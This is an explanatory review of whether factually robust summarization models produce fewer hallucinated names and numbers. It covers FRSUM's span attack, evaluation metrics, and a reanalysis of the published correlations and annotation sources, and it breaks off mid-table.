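# Robustness and Faithfulness in Text Generation: Does a More Robust Model Produce Fewer Hallucinated Facts?

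## What do "faithful", "hallucinated" and "robust" mean for a program that writes text?

Text generation is the production of written language by a computer program, usually from an input such as an article to summarize, a sentence to translate or a question to answer. Current programs write fluently but can still misstate the input. For example, one program summarized a CNN story about Nyia Parler, whom police in Maryland had taken into custody, and her quadriplegic son, who had spent days in the woods. The summary began "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41", which takes every detail from the story but gives the son his mother's name and age. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and notes that summarizers most often go wrong on names, numbers and pronouns.

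Researchers call such unsupported content a hallucination. They usually call a program robust when it is hard to push from the right name to the wrong one, but the word "robustness" covers several unrelated abilities. Whether a more robust program hallucinates less, as seems natural, depends on which ability is meant.

### How a generator arrives at a name

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already on the page. A name or a number often takes several tokens, and then the probabilities multiply. Let *x* be the source, *p* the words so far, and *s* a span, meaning a short run of words that carries one fact, with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Then

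P(*s* | *p*, *x*) = P(*s*₁ | *p*, *x*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *p*, *x*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁…*s*ₙ₋₁, *p*, *x*)

Suppose a model gives "Nyia" a probability of 0.6 after "Police arrested", and then gives "Parler" a probability of 0.9 after "Police arrested Nyia" (the numbers are invented). The full name has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A researcher can do the same calculation for any other name at that point in the sentence, and so can compare a true span with a false one without having the model generate either.

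A separate procedure turns the probabilities into text. It may take the most probable token each time, draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or extend several unfinished sentences in parallel and keep the most probable one (beam search). None of these methods checks the result against the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) also points out that most summarizers learn by raising the probability of each word in a human-written summary, which does not necessarily reward them for keeping to the article.

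### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A text is faithful when its source supports everything it states. It is factual when what it states is true, whether or not the source mentions it. The difference is clearest when the source is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. Repeating that date would be faithful but false. The model instead answers 1998, which is factual but unfaithful because the input doesn't support it.

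Hallucinations in the faithfulness sense come in two kinds, which Maynez and colleagues illustrate with a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination and will probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or mixes up what the source contains. One summarizer, for example, wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", though the article mentions Khan and the office without saying he held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the source, such as the first name in another summarizer's "Nigel Goldsmith". A third summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but this is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't give the year.

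Researchers disagree about whether adding a correct fact that is missing from the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge in a summary if it is true and improves the summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counts any unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even if it is accurate. Automatic faithfulness scores mostly follow the stricter rule, so a summary can lose points for adding a correct date that a reader would find useful.

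The right standard is even less obvious for a chatbot, which may have a document to work from or only its training. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. The paper proposes that every test state its "conflict policy", the rule for which takes precedence when the document and the facts about the world conflict.

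The meaning of "hallucination" has also shifted. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training stopped in 2023 and that names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. Older usage counts any false answer as a hallucination when the question comes without a source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly determines what a benchmark measures. Two papers can therefore both report fewer "extrinsic hallucinations" while counting different errors.

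### Four abilities that go by the name of robustness

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust model broadly, as one that keeps its performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts. The survey covers misspelled questions, very long inputs and malicious prompts, and it includes hallucination under robustness. If being robust partly means not hallucinating, then robust models hallucinate less by definition. Whether they do is a question for experiments only under a narrower definition of robustness.

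*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines factual robustness as a model's tendency to give the correct span a higher probability than wrong spans from the same source. The test keeps the article and the opening words of the summary fixed and varies only the candidate for the next name or number. In the paper's illustration, the correct name begins with "Alan", but the model gives a higher probability to "Galib", which comes from elsewhere in the article. This counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which a wrong span gets a higher probability than the correct one, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

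A model has input robustness if its output keeps its quality when the surface form of the input changes but the meaning doesn't. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, misspelled words, introduced capitalization errors and inserted common tokens at the start of a sentence, then compared the translations from before and after. When such a small change ruins a good translation, translation researchers call the result a "hallucination under perturbation". These hallucinations are failures of input robustness by definition, so using them to test whether robust models hallucinate less would be circular. An independent test has to use what researchers call natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered input.

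With resistance to false context, the question and its true answer stay fixed while the accuracy of the accompanying document varies. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the model has resisted the false document and, in doing so, been unfaithful to it. In this sense more robustness can mean less faithfulness, and how the answer is judged depends entirely on the conflict policy.

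Safety researchers use "robust" in another sense, to mean that a model keeps refusing harmful requests under pressure. For example, a chat model declines to explain how to make a poison, and the user tries again by presenting the same request as a scene in a novel. The harmful request and the proper response stay fixed, while the wording and the pressure vary. Zhang and colleagues treat such attack prompts as noisy input, along with spelling mistakes. But passing this test is no direct evidence about faithfulness, because the test need not involve a source document and a refusal states hardly any facts that could be wrong.

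### Two collections of news

Much of the evidence on summarization comes from two datasets of news articles with human-written summaries. CNN/DM combines articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the highlights published alongside them. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built from BBC articles, takes the introductory sentence of each article as the summary and the remainder as the source. Their comparison shows how differently the two are made:

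| | XSum | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for training | 204,045 | 90,266 | 196,961 |
| Average article, in words | 431.1 | 760.5 | 653.3 |
| Average summary, in words | 23.3 | 45.7 | 54.7 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Two-word sequences absent from the article | 83% | 54% | 54% |

A program can do well on CNN/DM by copying sentences, but on XSum it has to reword and condense, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. The human summary in XSum is the article's opening sentence, which the journalist did not write to repeat the body. Maynez and colleagues observe that this sentence often contains true information found nowhere else in the article. In the London example, the human summary also includes the year 2016. A model trained on such pairs is therefore trained on examples of unsupported additions.

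### Scoring a summary

The traditional score, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "Zac Goldsmith won the vote" and the summary is "Sadiq Khan won the vote", three of five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.6 although the summary names the wrong winner. ROUGE does not use the source article, so it can measure faithfulness only by accident.

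Human annotation is the standard that researchers use to check other measures of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues asked three trained annotators to compare each summary with its article, mark every unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic, and ignore the general quality of the writing. This work is slow, and annotators disagree. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing the labels but found the agreement too low to rely on, so they labelled their test sentences themselves.

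Other scores are based on textual entailment, in which one text, if true, makes another true. Kryściński and colleagues trained a classifier, FactCC, on artificial examples made from sentences in news articles. They paraphrased some sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back, which kept them correct. In others they negated the verb or swapped a pronoun, a number or a name, so that a lien of $12.6 million became one of $3.45 million. FactCC learned to distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones, given the full article. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article, where Wu and colleagues also find their wrong spans, so FactCC may detect improvement on that kind of error better than on others.

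SummaC checks a summary sentence by sentence. An entailment model estimates the probability that each article sentence entails each summary sentence. In the simpler version, each summary sentence keeps its highest score, and the average of these is the summary's score. Laban and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence summary whose third sentence is invented. The sentences' highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. When they gave the same model the whole article and the whole summary at once, it returned 0.91, too high to reveal the error. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the scores for a sentence. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

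*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary using two sets of questions. For the first set, one model generates questions from the summary, such as "Who is in custody?", and another answers them from the article. If the answers differ from those in the summary, the score falls. The second set is generated from the article and tests whether the summary covers the important points. The final score combines the two, so a low score can reflect an omission as well as a falsehood. QuestEval matches answers by shared words, so "ACL" gets no credit as a match for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

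More recent work often uses a large language model to judge whether the document supports the response. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) first disqualifies responses that fail to do what the user asked, since an evasive answer can easily be faithful, and then combines the verdicts of several judge models to reduce the bias of any one. Judges vary in accuracy. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best one disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst on up to 29%. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on meeting summaries using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On faithfulness, the judge's kappa was 0.62 with one annotator and 0.57 with the other, both lower than the annotators' kappa with each other. A judge tuned on one sample may also be less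 accurate on the next. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), one model's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on fresh examples, while another's stayed at about 0.71.

These errors matter for any comparison of robustness with faithfulness, which usually relies on a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. A value of 1 means they always rise and fall together, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. Random scoring errors tend to make a real link look weaker than it is. Errors that favour one type of model are worse, because they can make a link appear where none exists.

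### Why the two might go together

A model "prefers" a fact only in the sense that it gives the fact a higher probability. For example, two summarizers might each be about to write a name. The first gives the right name a probability of 0.45 and a wrong name from the same article 0.40. The second gives them 0.80 and 0.05. If the summarizers always choose the more probable name, both get it right. But in ordinary use, a summarizer continues from its own wording, which seldom matches the human summary, and every change of wording shifts the probabilities a little. A shift of 0.03 from the right name to the wrong one is enough to reverse the first summarizer's choice, while the second would need a shift of almost 0.38. If the summarizers instead draw names at random according to their probabilities, the first writes the wrong name 40% of the time and the second 5%.

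This is the intuition behind the 2022 hypothesis of Wu and colleagues that factually robust models write more faithful summaries. It applies best to mix-ups among things the source mentions. It applies less well to "Nigel Goldsmith", since a test that draws its wrong names from the article would not include "Nigel". A wide margin also helps only if the model favors the correct name. A model that gives the wrong name a probability of 0.80 may keep writing it despite any number of misspellings and rewordings.

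## Do models that resist unfaithful spans write more faithful summaries?

Wu and colleagues tested their hypothesis on five summarizers and two datasets. On each dataset, the summarizers with lower attack success rates mostly wrote fewer summaries with factual errors. This pattern is almost perfect on XSum and weaker on CNN/DM. But there are only five summarizers, their error counts come from three different studies, and the test leaves out the most common kind of error on XSum. In this section, "robustness" means factual robustness.

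### How the test works

The test uses an article, its reference summary and the model's probabilities, without having the model write a summary. Wu and colleagues extract each name and number from the reference and treat it as a target span, *s*. The words before it in the reference form the prompt. The rival spans are the names and numbers in the article that differ from the target.

The comparison goes one token at a time. Let P(*s*₁…*s*ₜ) be the probability that the model gives to the first *t* tokens of the target, which is the product of those tokens' individual probabilities. Let P(*r*₁…*r*ₜ) be the same quantity for a rival *r*. At step *t*, the test records the largest lead that any rival has over the target, or zero if no rival is ahead:

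*d*ₜ = max over all rivals *r* of max(P(*r*₁…*r*ₜ) − P(*s*₁…*s*ₜ), 0)

For a target of *n* tokens, the test then averages these leads:

*d* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The attack succeeds if *d* is greater than zero. The attack success rate for a whole dataset is

*E* = (number of target spans with *d* > 0) / (number of target spans)

Rivals often differ in length from the target. The test cuts longer ones to *n* tokens and pads shorter ones with a token of probability zero, so a short rival no longer counts in the comparison after its last real token.

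No lead can be negative, so the average is above zero whenever any rival is ahead at any step. The rate therefore counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.9. It leaves out the margin between right and wrong, although a wide margin should protect a summarizer when its wording departs from the reference.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference summary reads "Conservatives have picked Zac Goldsmith", and the article also mentions Sadiq Khan. The prompt is "Conservatives have picked". Treat each word as one token and suppose that the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

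| | After one token | After two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target: "Zac Goldsmith" | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Rival: "Sadiq Khan" | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 |
| Rival's lead | 0.05 | 0 |

The average lead is (0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.025, so the attack succeeds. Yet the model gives the full correct name a higher probability than the full wrong one.

The test is therefore stricter than the paper's own definition of factual robustness. That definition only requires the faithful text to be more probable than every rival, with no condition on the first token. (As printed, it compares the probability of a whole summary with that of single spans. Almost every model would fail such a comparison, because a long text is nearly always less probable than a short name, so the intended comparison must be between spans.)

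Whether the extra strictness is reasonable depends on how the summarizer selects tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "Sadiq" and most likely continues with "Khan". In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) found that in real errors the later tokens of a wrong name usually have high probability, so a summarizer that has started a wrong name tends to finish it. A summarizer that uses beam search can keep both beginnings, compare the full names and end up with the right one. Wu and colleagues generate their summaries with beam search, so their test probably counts some failures that would not appear in the summaries.

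Other details of the procedure affect the rate. The rule for choosing rivals excludes only spans identical to the target. The article on the London election refers to the same man as "Zac Goldsmith" and "Mr Goldsmith". If the target is "Zac Goldsmith" and the model gives "Goldsmith" a higher probability, the attack counts as successful even though both names are correct. The attack also has more chances to succeed in an article with thirty names than in one with three. These effects matter less when every system is tested on the same articles, but they make it risky to compare rates across datasets.

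### Five summarizers, two datasets

The five systems differ mainly in their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text before it learns a task such as summarization. TransS2S has none and learns only from articles and their summaries. BERTSum starts partly from BERT, an earlier pretrained language model. T5, BART and PEGASUS are pretrained throughout. Wu and colleagues give the following attack success rates, together with the share of summaries in which human judges found an error:

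| | XSum: attack success | XSum: incorrect summaries | CNN/DM: attack success | CNN/DM: incorrect summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 53.1% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 40.1% | 83.7% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| BART | 26.7% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 60.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Even PEGASUS, the most robust of the five models, ranks an unfaithful span above the faithful one in more than a fifth of cases. On XSum, attacks on PEGASUS succeed more often for numbers (29.0%) than for names (20.0%), while on CNN/DM they succeed more often for names (29.6%) than for numbers (22.2%). All four pretrained models show the same reversal. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of numbers on XSum to the dataset's style, which requires a model to understand and reword a figure, whereas on CNN/DM it can often copy the figure.

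On XSum, ranking the systems by attack success rate gives the same order as ranking them by share of incorrect summaries. On CNN/DM, only T5 and BERTSum are out of order. The attacks succeed more often on T5, but it has half a percentage point fewer incorrect summaries, a difference far too small to mean anything in samples of a few hundred summaries or fewer. BERTSum, T5 and BART have almost the same share of incorrect summaries on CNN/DM, between 24.7% and 27.2%, although their attack success rates range from 29.0% to 37.5%. The attack success rates of BART and PEGASUS are less than one point apart, but BART has nearly twice as many incorrect summaries.

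### Why the published correlation is too low

Wu and colleagues report a Pearson coefficient of 0.57 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.60 between the attack success rate and the share of incorrect summaries, which they describe as good consistency. They calculated both coefficients from ten points, pooling five from each dataset. With ten points, unrelated quantities would give a Pearson coefficient at least this far from zero about 9% of the time, so the Pearson result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

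Calculating the coefficient separately for each dataset gives a very different picture:

| Points included | Pearson coefficient |
|---|---|
| All ten, pooled (as published) | 0.57 |
| XSum, five systems | 0.99 |
| CNN/DM, five systems | 0.94 |
| XSum without TransS2S | 0.997 |
| CNN/DM without TransS2S | 0.68 |
| All ten, relative to each dataset's average | 0.87 |

Pooling the datasets lowers the figure because they differ greatly in errors but hardly at all in attack success. The average attack success rate is 35.9% on XSum and 35.2% on CNN/DM, but the average share of incorrect summaries is 78.0% on XSum and 33.3% on CNN/DM. The contrast is clearest for T5, where attacks succeed on 37.3% of spans on XSum and 37.5% on CNN/DM, yet 82.0% of XSum summaries and only 26.7% of CNN/DM summaries are incorrect. About 62% of the variation in the share of incorrect summaries comes from the gap between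 the datasets, which the attack success rate cannot explain.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, warn against this kind of pooling. They compared automatic scores with human judgments of individual summaries and found that some scores correlated with the judgments when they pooled all datasets and systems, but hardly did within any one of them. They therefore use a partial correlation, which subtracts each group's average before correlating. Pooling inflated some correlations in their data, but it makes the hypothesis look worse in the data of Wu and colleagues, where removing each dataset's average raises the coefficient from 0.57 to 0.87.

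The table shows that, within a single dataset, the more robust systems tend to be more faithful. But the attack success rate alone is not enough to predict how many errors a system will make, since T5 has about the same rate on both datasets but three times as many incorrect summaries on one as on the other.

The separate coefficients should also be read with some caution, since five points can easily produce a high value. The standard 95% confidence interval for the CNN/DM coefficient runs from about 0.3 to almost 1. Most of that correlation also depends on TransS2S, which is far worse than the other systems in both columns. Without it, the coefficient is 0.68, and with four points a value at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in three. The XSum result does not depend on TransS2S in this way. The five systems also differ in size, pretraining and ROUGE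 scores, and any of these differences might explain the pattern just as well.

### Error counts from three studies

Three groups of annotators judged the five systems, and each group read different articles and followed different rules. Wu and colleagues labelled T5 themselves, took the figures for TransS2S and BERTSum from Pagnoni and colleagues, and those for BART and PEGASUS from Cao and Wang.

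Pagnoni and colleagues used 250 articles from each dataset. Three crowd workers judged every sentence, and a summary counted as incorrect if the majority found an error in at least one of its sentences. Any information in a summary that was not in the article counted as an error. Cao and Wang used 150 articles from each dataset and two annotators, who discussed their disagreements. The annotators looked up unsupported statements on Wikipedia and, if Wikipedia confirmed them, marked them as "world knowledge" instead of errors. For example, they labelled "Pakistan" as world knowledge in a summary that said an aid worker was killed there, because the article mentions the city of Quetta but not the country.

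The more lenient rule therefore applies to BART and PEGASUS, the two most robust systems, and this alone would produce some correlation between robustness and faithfulness. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, 73.1% of the summaries by BERTS2S, another system based on BERT, contained unsupported material. Leaving out the summaries whose additions were true would reduce this to 65.3%. A difference of about eight points could account for a good part of the 17-point gap between BERTSum and BART on XSum, but not all of it. On CNN/DM the rule seems to matter little, since Pagnoni and colleagues found 23.8% of BART's summaries there incorrect, close to the 24.7% in the table.

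More seriously, some of the borrowed figures belong to other systems. The table's 74.8% for TransS2S on CNN/DM comes from an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Pagnoni and colleagues did not judge any TransS2S model on CNN/DM. The 83.7% for BERTSum on XSum belongs to BERTS2S, which uses BERT to initialize both the part that reads the article and the part that writes the summary. The 96.9% for TransS2S on XSum does come from a model of that name, but the one Maynez and colleagues trained has 12 layers, while the one Wu and colleagues describe has 6. In these three cases, the attack success rate and the error count describe different models.

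The LSTM figure matters most because the CNN/DM correlation depends heavily on TransS2S. Systems without pretraining vary widely on that dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 74.8% of the LSTM's summaries but in only 26.5% of those by a pointer-generator, a network that can copy words directly from the article. Nobody knows where Wu and colleagues' TransS2S model would fall between these. If its true error rate were 26.5%, the CNN/DM correlation would drop from 0.94 to about 0.54.

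Automatic scores give some reason to suspect that the borrowed figure is too high. Wu and colleagues also scored four of the systems with FactCC and SummaC, for which higher values mean more faithful summaries. On CNN/DM, both scores put the least robust system first:

| | Attack success | FactCC | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 48.0% | 83.3 | 79.1 |
| T5 | 37.5% | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| BERTSum | 33.4% | 75.7 | 71.7 |
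| BART | 29.0% | 80.7 | 78.7 |

The FactCC scores might be wrong, since FactCC had a partial correlation of only 0.36 with human judgments on CNN/DM in tests by Pagnoni and colleagues. But they also found that on CNN/DM, entailment-based scores such as FactCC worked better on systems without pretraining, so the high score for TransS2S is hard to attribute to a weakness with that type of system. On XSum, FactCC barely separates the four systems, scoring them all between 23.6 and 24.2, while the human judgments in the main table range from 66.7% to 96.9% incorrect. Settling the question would require human judgments of TransS2S's own CNN/DM summaries.

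A second set of human labels provides a check on the XSum figures. Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators had already judged the same systems. The two studies differ considerably: the earlier one found unsupported content in 79.3% of TransS2S summaries and 73.1% of BERTS2S summaries, while the later one found it in 96.9% and 83.7%. One reason is that Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only when all three annotators had marked it, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues required only a majority.

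Replacing the two figures with the earlier ones lowers the XSum coefficient from 0.99 to 0.81. T5, which is third in robustness, then has the most incorrect summaries. The correlation is still clearly positive, but with five systems it is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The near-perfect correlation therefore depends partly on whose annotations one uses.

### When the reference summary is not supported

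The test treats the span in the reference as correct, which is doubtful for many spans in XSum. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check XSum's human-written references as well as machine-written summaries, and 76.9% of the references contained something the article did not support, about as many as for the summarizers they examined. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several research groups have turned to human annotation of both XSum and CNN/DM because they could not assume the references were right.

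Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, had the same problem when they needed references that the article fully supports. They checked 500 references from XSum and 100 from CNN/DM, making the smallest changes that would remove unsupported content. They edited roughly 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DM references in the finished set. Most edits removed or replaced details that were true but not in the article.

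An example in the appendix of Wu and colleagues shows how this affects the attack. The article is about the equestrian event at the Rio Olympics, which a rider named Jung won. The reference summary is about a different competition, the Badminton Horse Trials, where Michael Jung is closing in on a £240,000 bonus prize. The article mentions neither the prize nor Badminton. When the test reaches the prize, the target is "£240,000" and the rivals are numbers that do occur in the article. A model that keeps strictly to the article will probably rank a rival above "£240,000", in which case the attack succeeds. A model that gives "£240,000" the highest probability counts as robust, although writing it would be a hallucination.

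On spans like this, the test rewards unfaithfulness. It may also reward background knowledge, since a model trained on a lot of sports news could give "Michael" a high probability after "Germany's" without using the article. A reference can contain one unsupported name and three supported ones, and neither Maynez and colleagues nor Tam and colleagues counted what share of the individual names and numbers was unsupported. It is therefore hard to estimate how much this distorts the attack success rate. The distortion must still be larger on XSum than on CNN/DM, so it is odd that the correlation is stronger on XSum. Perhaps the test there measures knowledge of the news as well as robustness, and models with more of this knowledge also make fewer errors. Wu and colleagues could have ruled this out by limiting the targets to spans that appear in the article.

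### Errors that the test does not cover

Because all the rivals come from the article, the test covers mixed-up facts (intrinsic hallucinations) but not invented ones (extrinsic hallucinations). Wu and colleagues justify this choice by citing Maynez and colleagues for the claim that intrinsic hallucinations are the most frequent kind. But that study found extrinsic hallucinations more often. Among the summaries by BERTS2S, 64.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination and 16.9% an intrinsic one, and the other systems had similar proportions. Cao and Wang also found that extrinsic errors were more common in newer models' summaries on XSum, with at least one in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's.

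The share of incorrect summaries also includes mistakes that have nothing to do with names or numbers. Pagnoni and colleagues sorted the errors they found into categories, and two of these, wrong entities and wrong circumstances (such as a time or place), are close to what the attack imitates. On CNN/DM, these two categories made up 33% of BART's errors and 47% of BERTSum's. Another 33% of BART's errors were pronouns or similar expressions that referred to the wrong thing or to nothing in the summary, and the rest included ungrammatical sentences and information from outside the article. So on CNN/DM, at least half of the errors that human judges found in these systems' summaries were of kinds the attack doesn't test.

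The probabilities that Cao and Wang examined suggest one reason why a test of mix-ups correlates so well with errors that are mostly inventions. When BART summarized an article about the footballer Wayne Rooney, it wrote falsely that his testimonial match was against Manchester City. It also added his first name, "Wayne", which was correct but not in the article. BART had given the first token of "Manchester City" a probability of only 0.10, and "Wayne" a probability of 0.92. Across their sample, the first token of an invented name or number tended to have a low probability.

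A low probability at the first token usually means that no candidate is much more probable than the others. A wrong name from the article then needs little probability to become the top candidate, so the model is easy to attack. When the same model generates freely, a name from outside the article can become the top candidate just as easily. The attack success rate might therefore indicate how often a model has no clear top candidate for a fact, and so relate indirectly to invented facts as well as mix-ups. This fits the results on XSum, but Wu and colleagues did not test it. They could have added plausible names from outside the article to the wrong candidates and checked whether the same models failed.

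### Human wording and the model's own

During the attack, the model continues from a journalist's wording instead of its own. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in English-to-German machine translation. Translation researchers often use a similar method, in which they give a model a correct translation and an altered one and record which has the higher probability.

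Vamvas and Sennrich tested for errors that translation models almost never make. For one test set, they replaced a random noun in the correct translation with "Ding", the German word for "thing". In a good test, the models should give the correct version the higher probability practically every time. They used two kinds of model, a large one and a smaller "distilled" one that had learned to imitate the large one's translations. With human-written translations, the distilled models gave the correct version the higher probability in 94.7% of cases, which would wrongly suggest that they write "Ding" for other nouns about one time in twenty. With machine-written translations, which are closer to what the models would produce, the figure rose to 98.7%.

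For a comparison between models, a second result is more important. One test set looked at a mistake that translation models do make, the loss of the German prefix "un-", which turns "unexpectedly" into "expectedly". The models gave the correct version the higher probability in these shares of cases:

| | Large models | Distilled models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written translations | 94.0% | 78.3% | 15.7 points |
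| Machine-written translations | 96.7% | 93.9% | 2.8 points |

Most of the apparent difference between the two kinds of model disappears with machine-written text, because it came from the distilled models' difficulty with human wording, which they had never seen in training. The summarizers that Wu and colleagues compared all learned from human-written summaries, so the effect is probably smaller for them. But a weaker summarizer may still assign a journalist's phrasing a lower probability than a stronger one does, and could then fail more attacks than its own summaries would suggest. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building such tests from machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a model will write. They also point out that human-written text is useful for measuring how a model handles unfamiliar contexts. By that reasoning, the attack success rate may be a fair measure of robustness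 but a poor predictor of errors in practice.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) also explains that picking the better of several given answers generally requires less precise probabilities than producing the right answer, which the model has to rank above everything else it could write. In a summarizer, a correct name can be more probable than every other name in the article and still less probable than "a man" or a name from outside the article. The same paper warns that a fixed list of options can favor some answers for irrelevant reasons, such as how common the words are. Wu and colleagues compare raw probabilities, so a frequent name like "London" has an advantage over "Flintshire" whatever the article is about.

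### Later work with similar tests

Wu and colleagues published their paper in December 2022 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. No one appears to have repeated the measurement since with other summarizers, or with labels from a single group of annotators, so the evidence for this exact measure is still the ten pairs of numbers in the original table. But several later benchmarks use a related design, and some of them avoid its weak points.

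The benchmark by Tam and colleagues, called FIB, comes closest. It uses XSum and CNN/DM and compares the probabilities of a faithful and an unfaithful text, but the texts are whole summaries. The faithful ones are the references that the researchers had checked and, where necessary, corrected. The unfaithful ones are real mistakes by 22 summarizers, so on XSum they can contain invented facts as well as mix-ups. FIB also corrects for summaries that are probable regardless of the article. It takes the average log-probability per token with the article as input and subtracts the same average without the article. In simplified form, for a summary with *T* tokens:

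score = (1/*T*) × [log P(summary | article) − log P(summary)]

A common name gains little from this score, because it is likely in both terms. Tam and colleagues scored large language models this way, including BLOOM, which gave the faithful summary the higher score in 72.4% of pairs on XSum. FIB uses this accuracy as a proxy for a model's faithfulness. Unlike the table of Wu and colleagues, which covers five systems, FIB does not include a human count of the errors in each model's own summaries, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute the correlation.

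*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) extends the design beyond summarization. Its method takes a sentence from a document, keeps all the preceding text as the prompt, and has a language model write several false versions of the sentence. These versions can change events and relations between people as well as names, so they cover some errors that the span test misses. But the score measures factuality, because there is no separate source to be faithful to.

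Other research on names looks for errors within a text rather than comparing models. *HalluEntity* (2025) provides 18,785 annotated entities from biographies written by ChatGPT and uses them to test whether a model's uncertainty about an entity's tokens can help identify false entities. The better-performing methods also use the surrounding context.

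## Do model size, pretraining data or ROUGE scores explain the link?

In this section, "robustness" means factual robustness, the tendency to rank a correct name or number above wrong ones from the same article. Among the five summarizers that Wu and colleagues compared, the more robust ones are also mostly larger, better pretrained and higher in ROUGE. Any of these differences could produce the link between robustness and faithfulness. The published figures cannot rule them out, because ROUGE tracks the human error counts about as closely as the attack success rate does. Evidence from other models suggests that size alone matters less than one might expect, and that training data matter more.

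### Several improvements at once

Wu and colleagues note that better pretraining raises ROUGE scores, robustness and faithfulness together. This finding is also a problem for their hypothesis. Pretraining on a large amount of text might teach a summarizer which names belong with which events, and also how journalists phrase things. The correct name would then become more probable, so fewer attacks would succeed and the summaries would contain fewer errors. Their wording would also come closer to the reference. All three measures would improve, yet making the model more robust in some other way might not remove any errors.

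Comparing the five systems does little to separate these possibilities, because size, amount of pretraining data and type of pretraining all vary among them. TransS2S is a small six-layer network with no pretraining. Wu and colleagues used the "base" version of T5 but the "large" versions of BART and PEGASUS, which have the lowest attack success rates on both datasets. Cao and Wang attribute PEGASUS's advantage over BART to its larger amount of pretraining data. But PEGASUS was also pretrained on a different task, restoring whole sentences removed from a document, which is much closer to summarizing than BART's task of repairing corrupted text.

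### ROUGE predicts the errors about as well

The same table that contains the attack success rates also lists each system's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference summary:

| | XSum: ROUGE-L | XSum: incorrect summaries | CNN/DM: ROUGE-L | CNN/DM: incorrect summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 24.0 | 96.9% | 35.9 | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 31.2 | 83.7% | 38.8 | 27.2% |
| T5 | 33.1 | 82.0% | 40.2 | 26.7% |
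| BART | 36.9 | 66.7% | 40.5 | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 39.1 | 60.7% | 40.5 | 13.3% |

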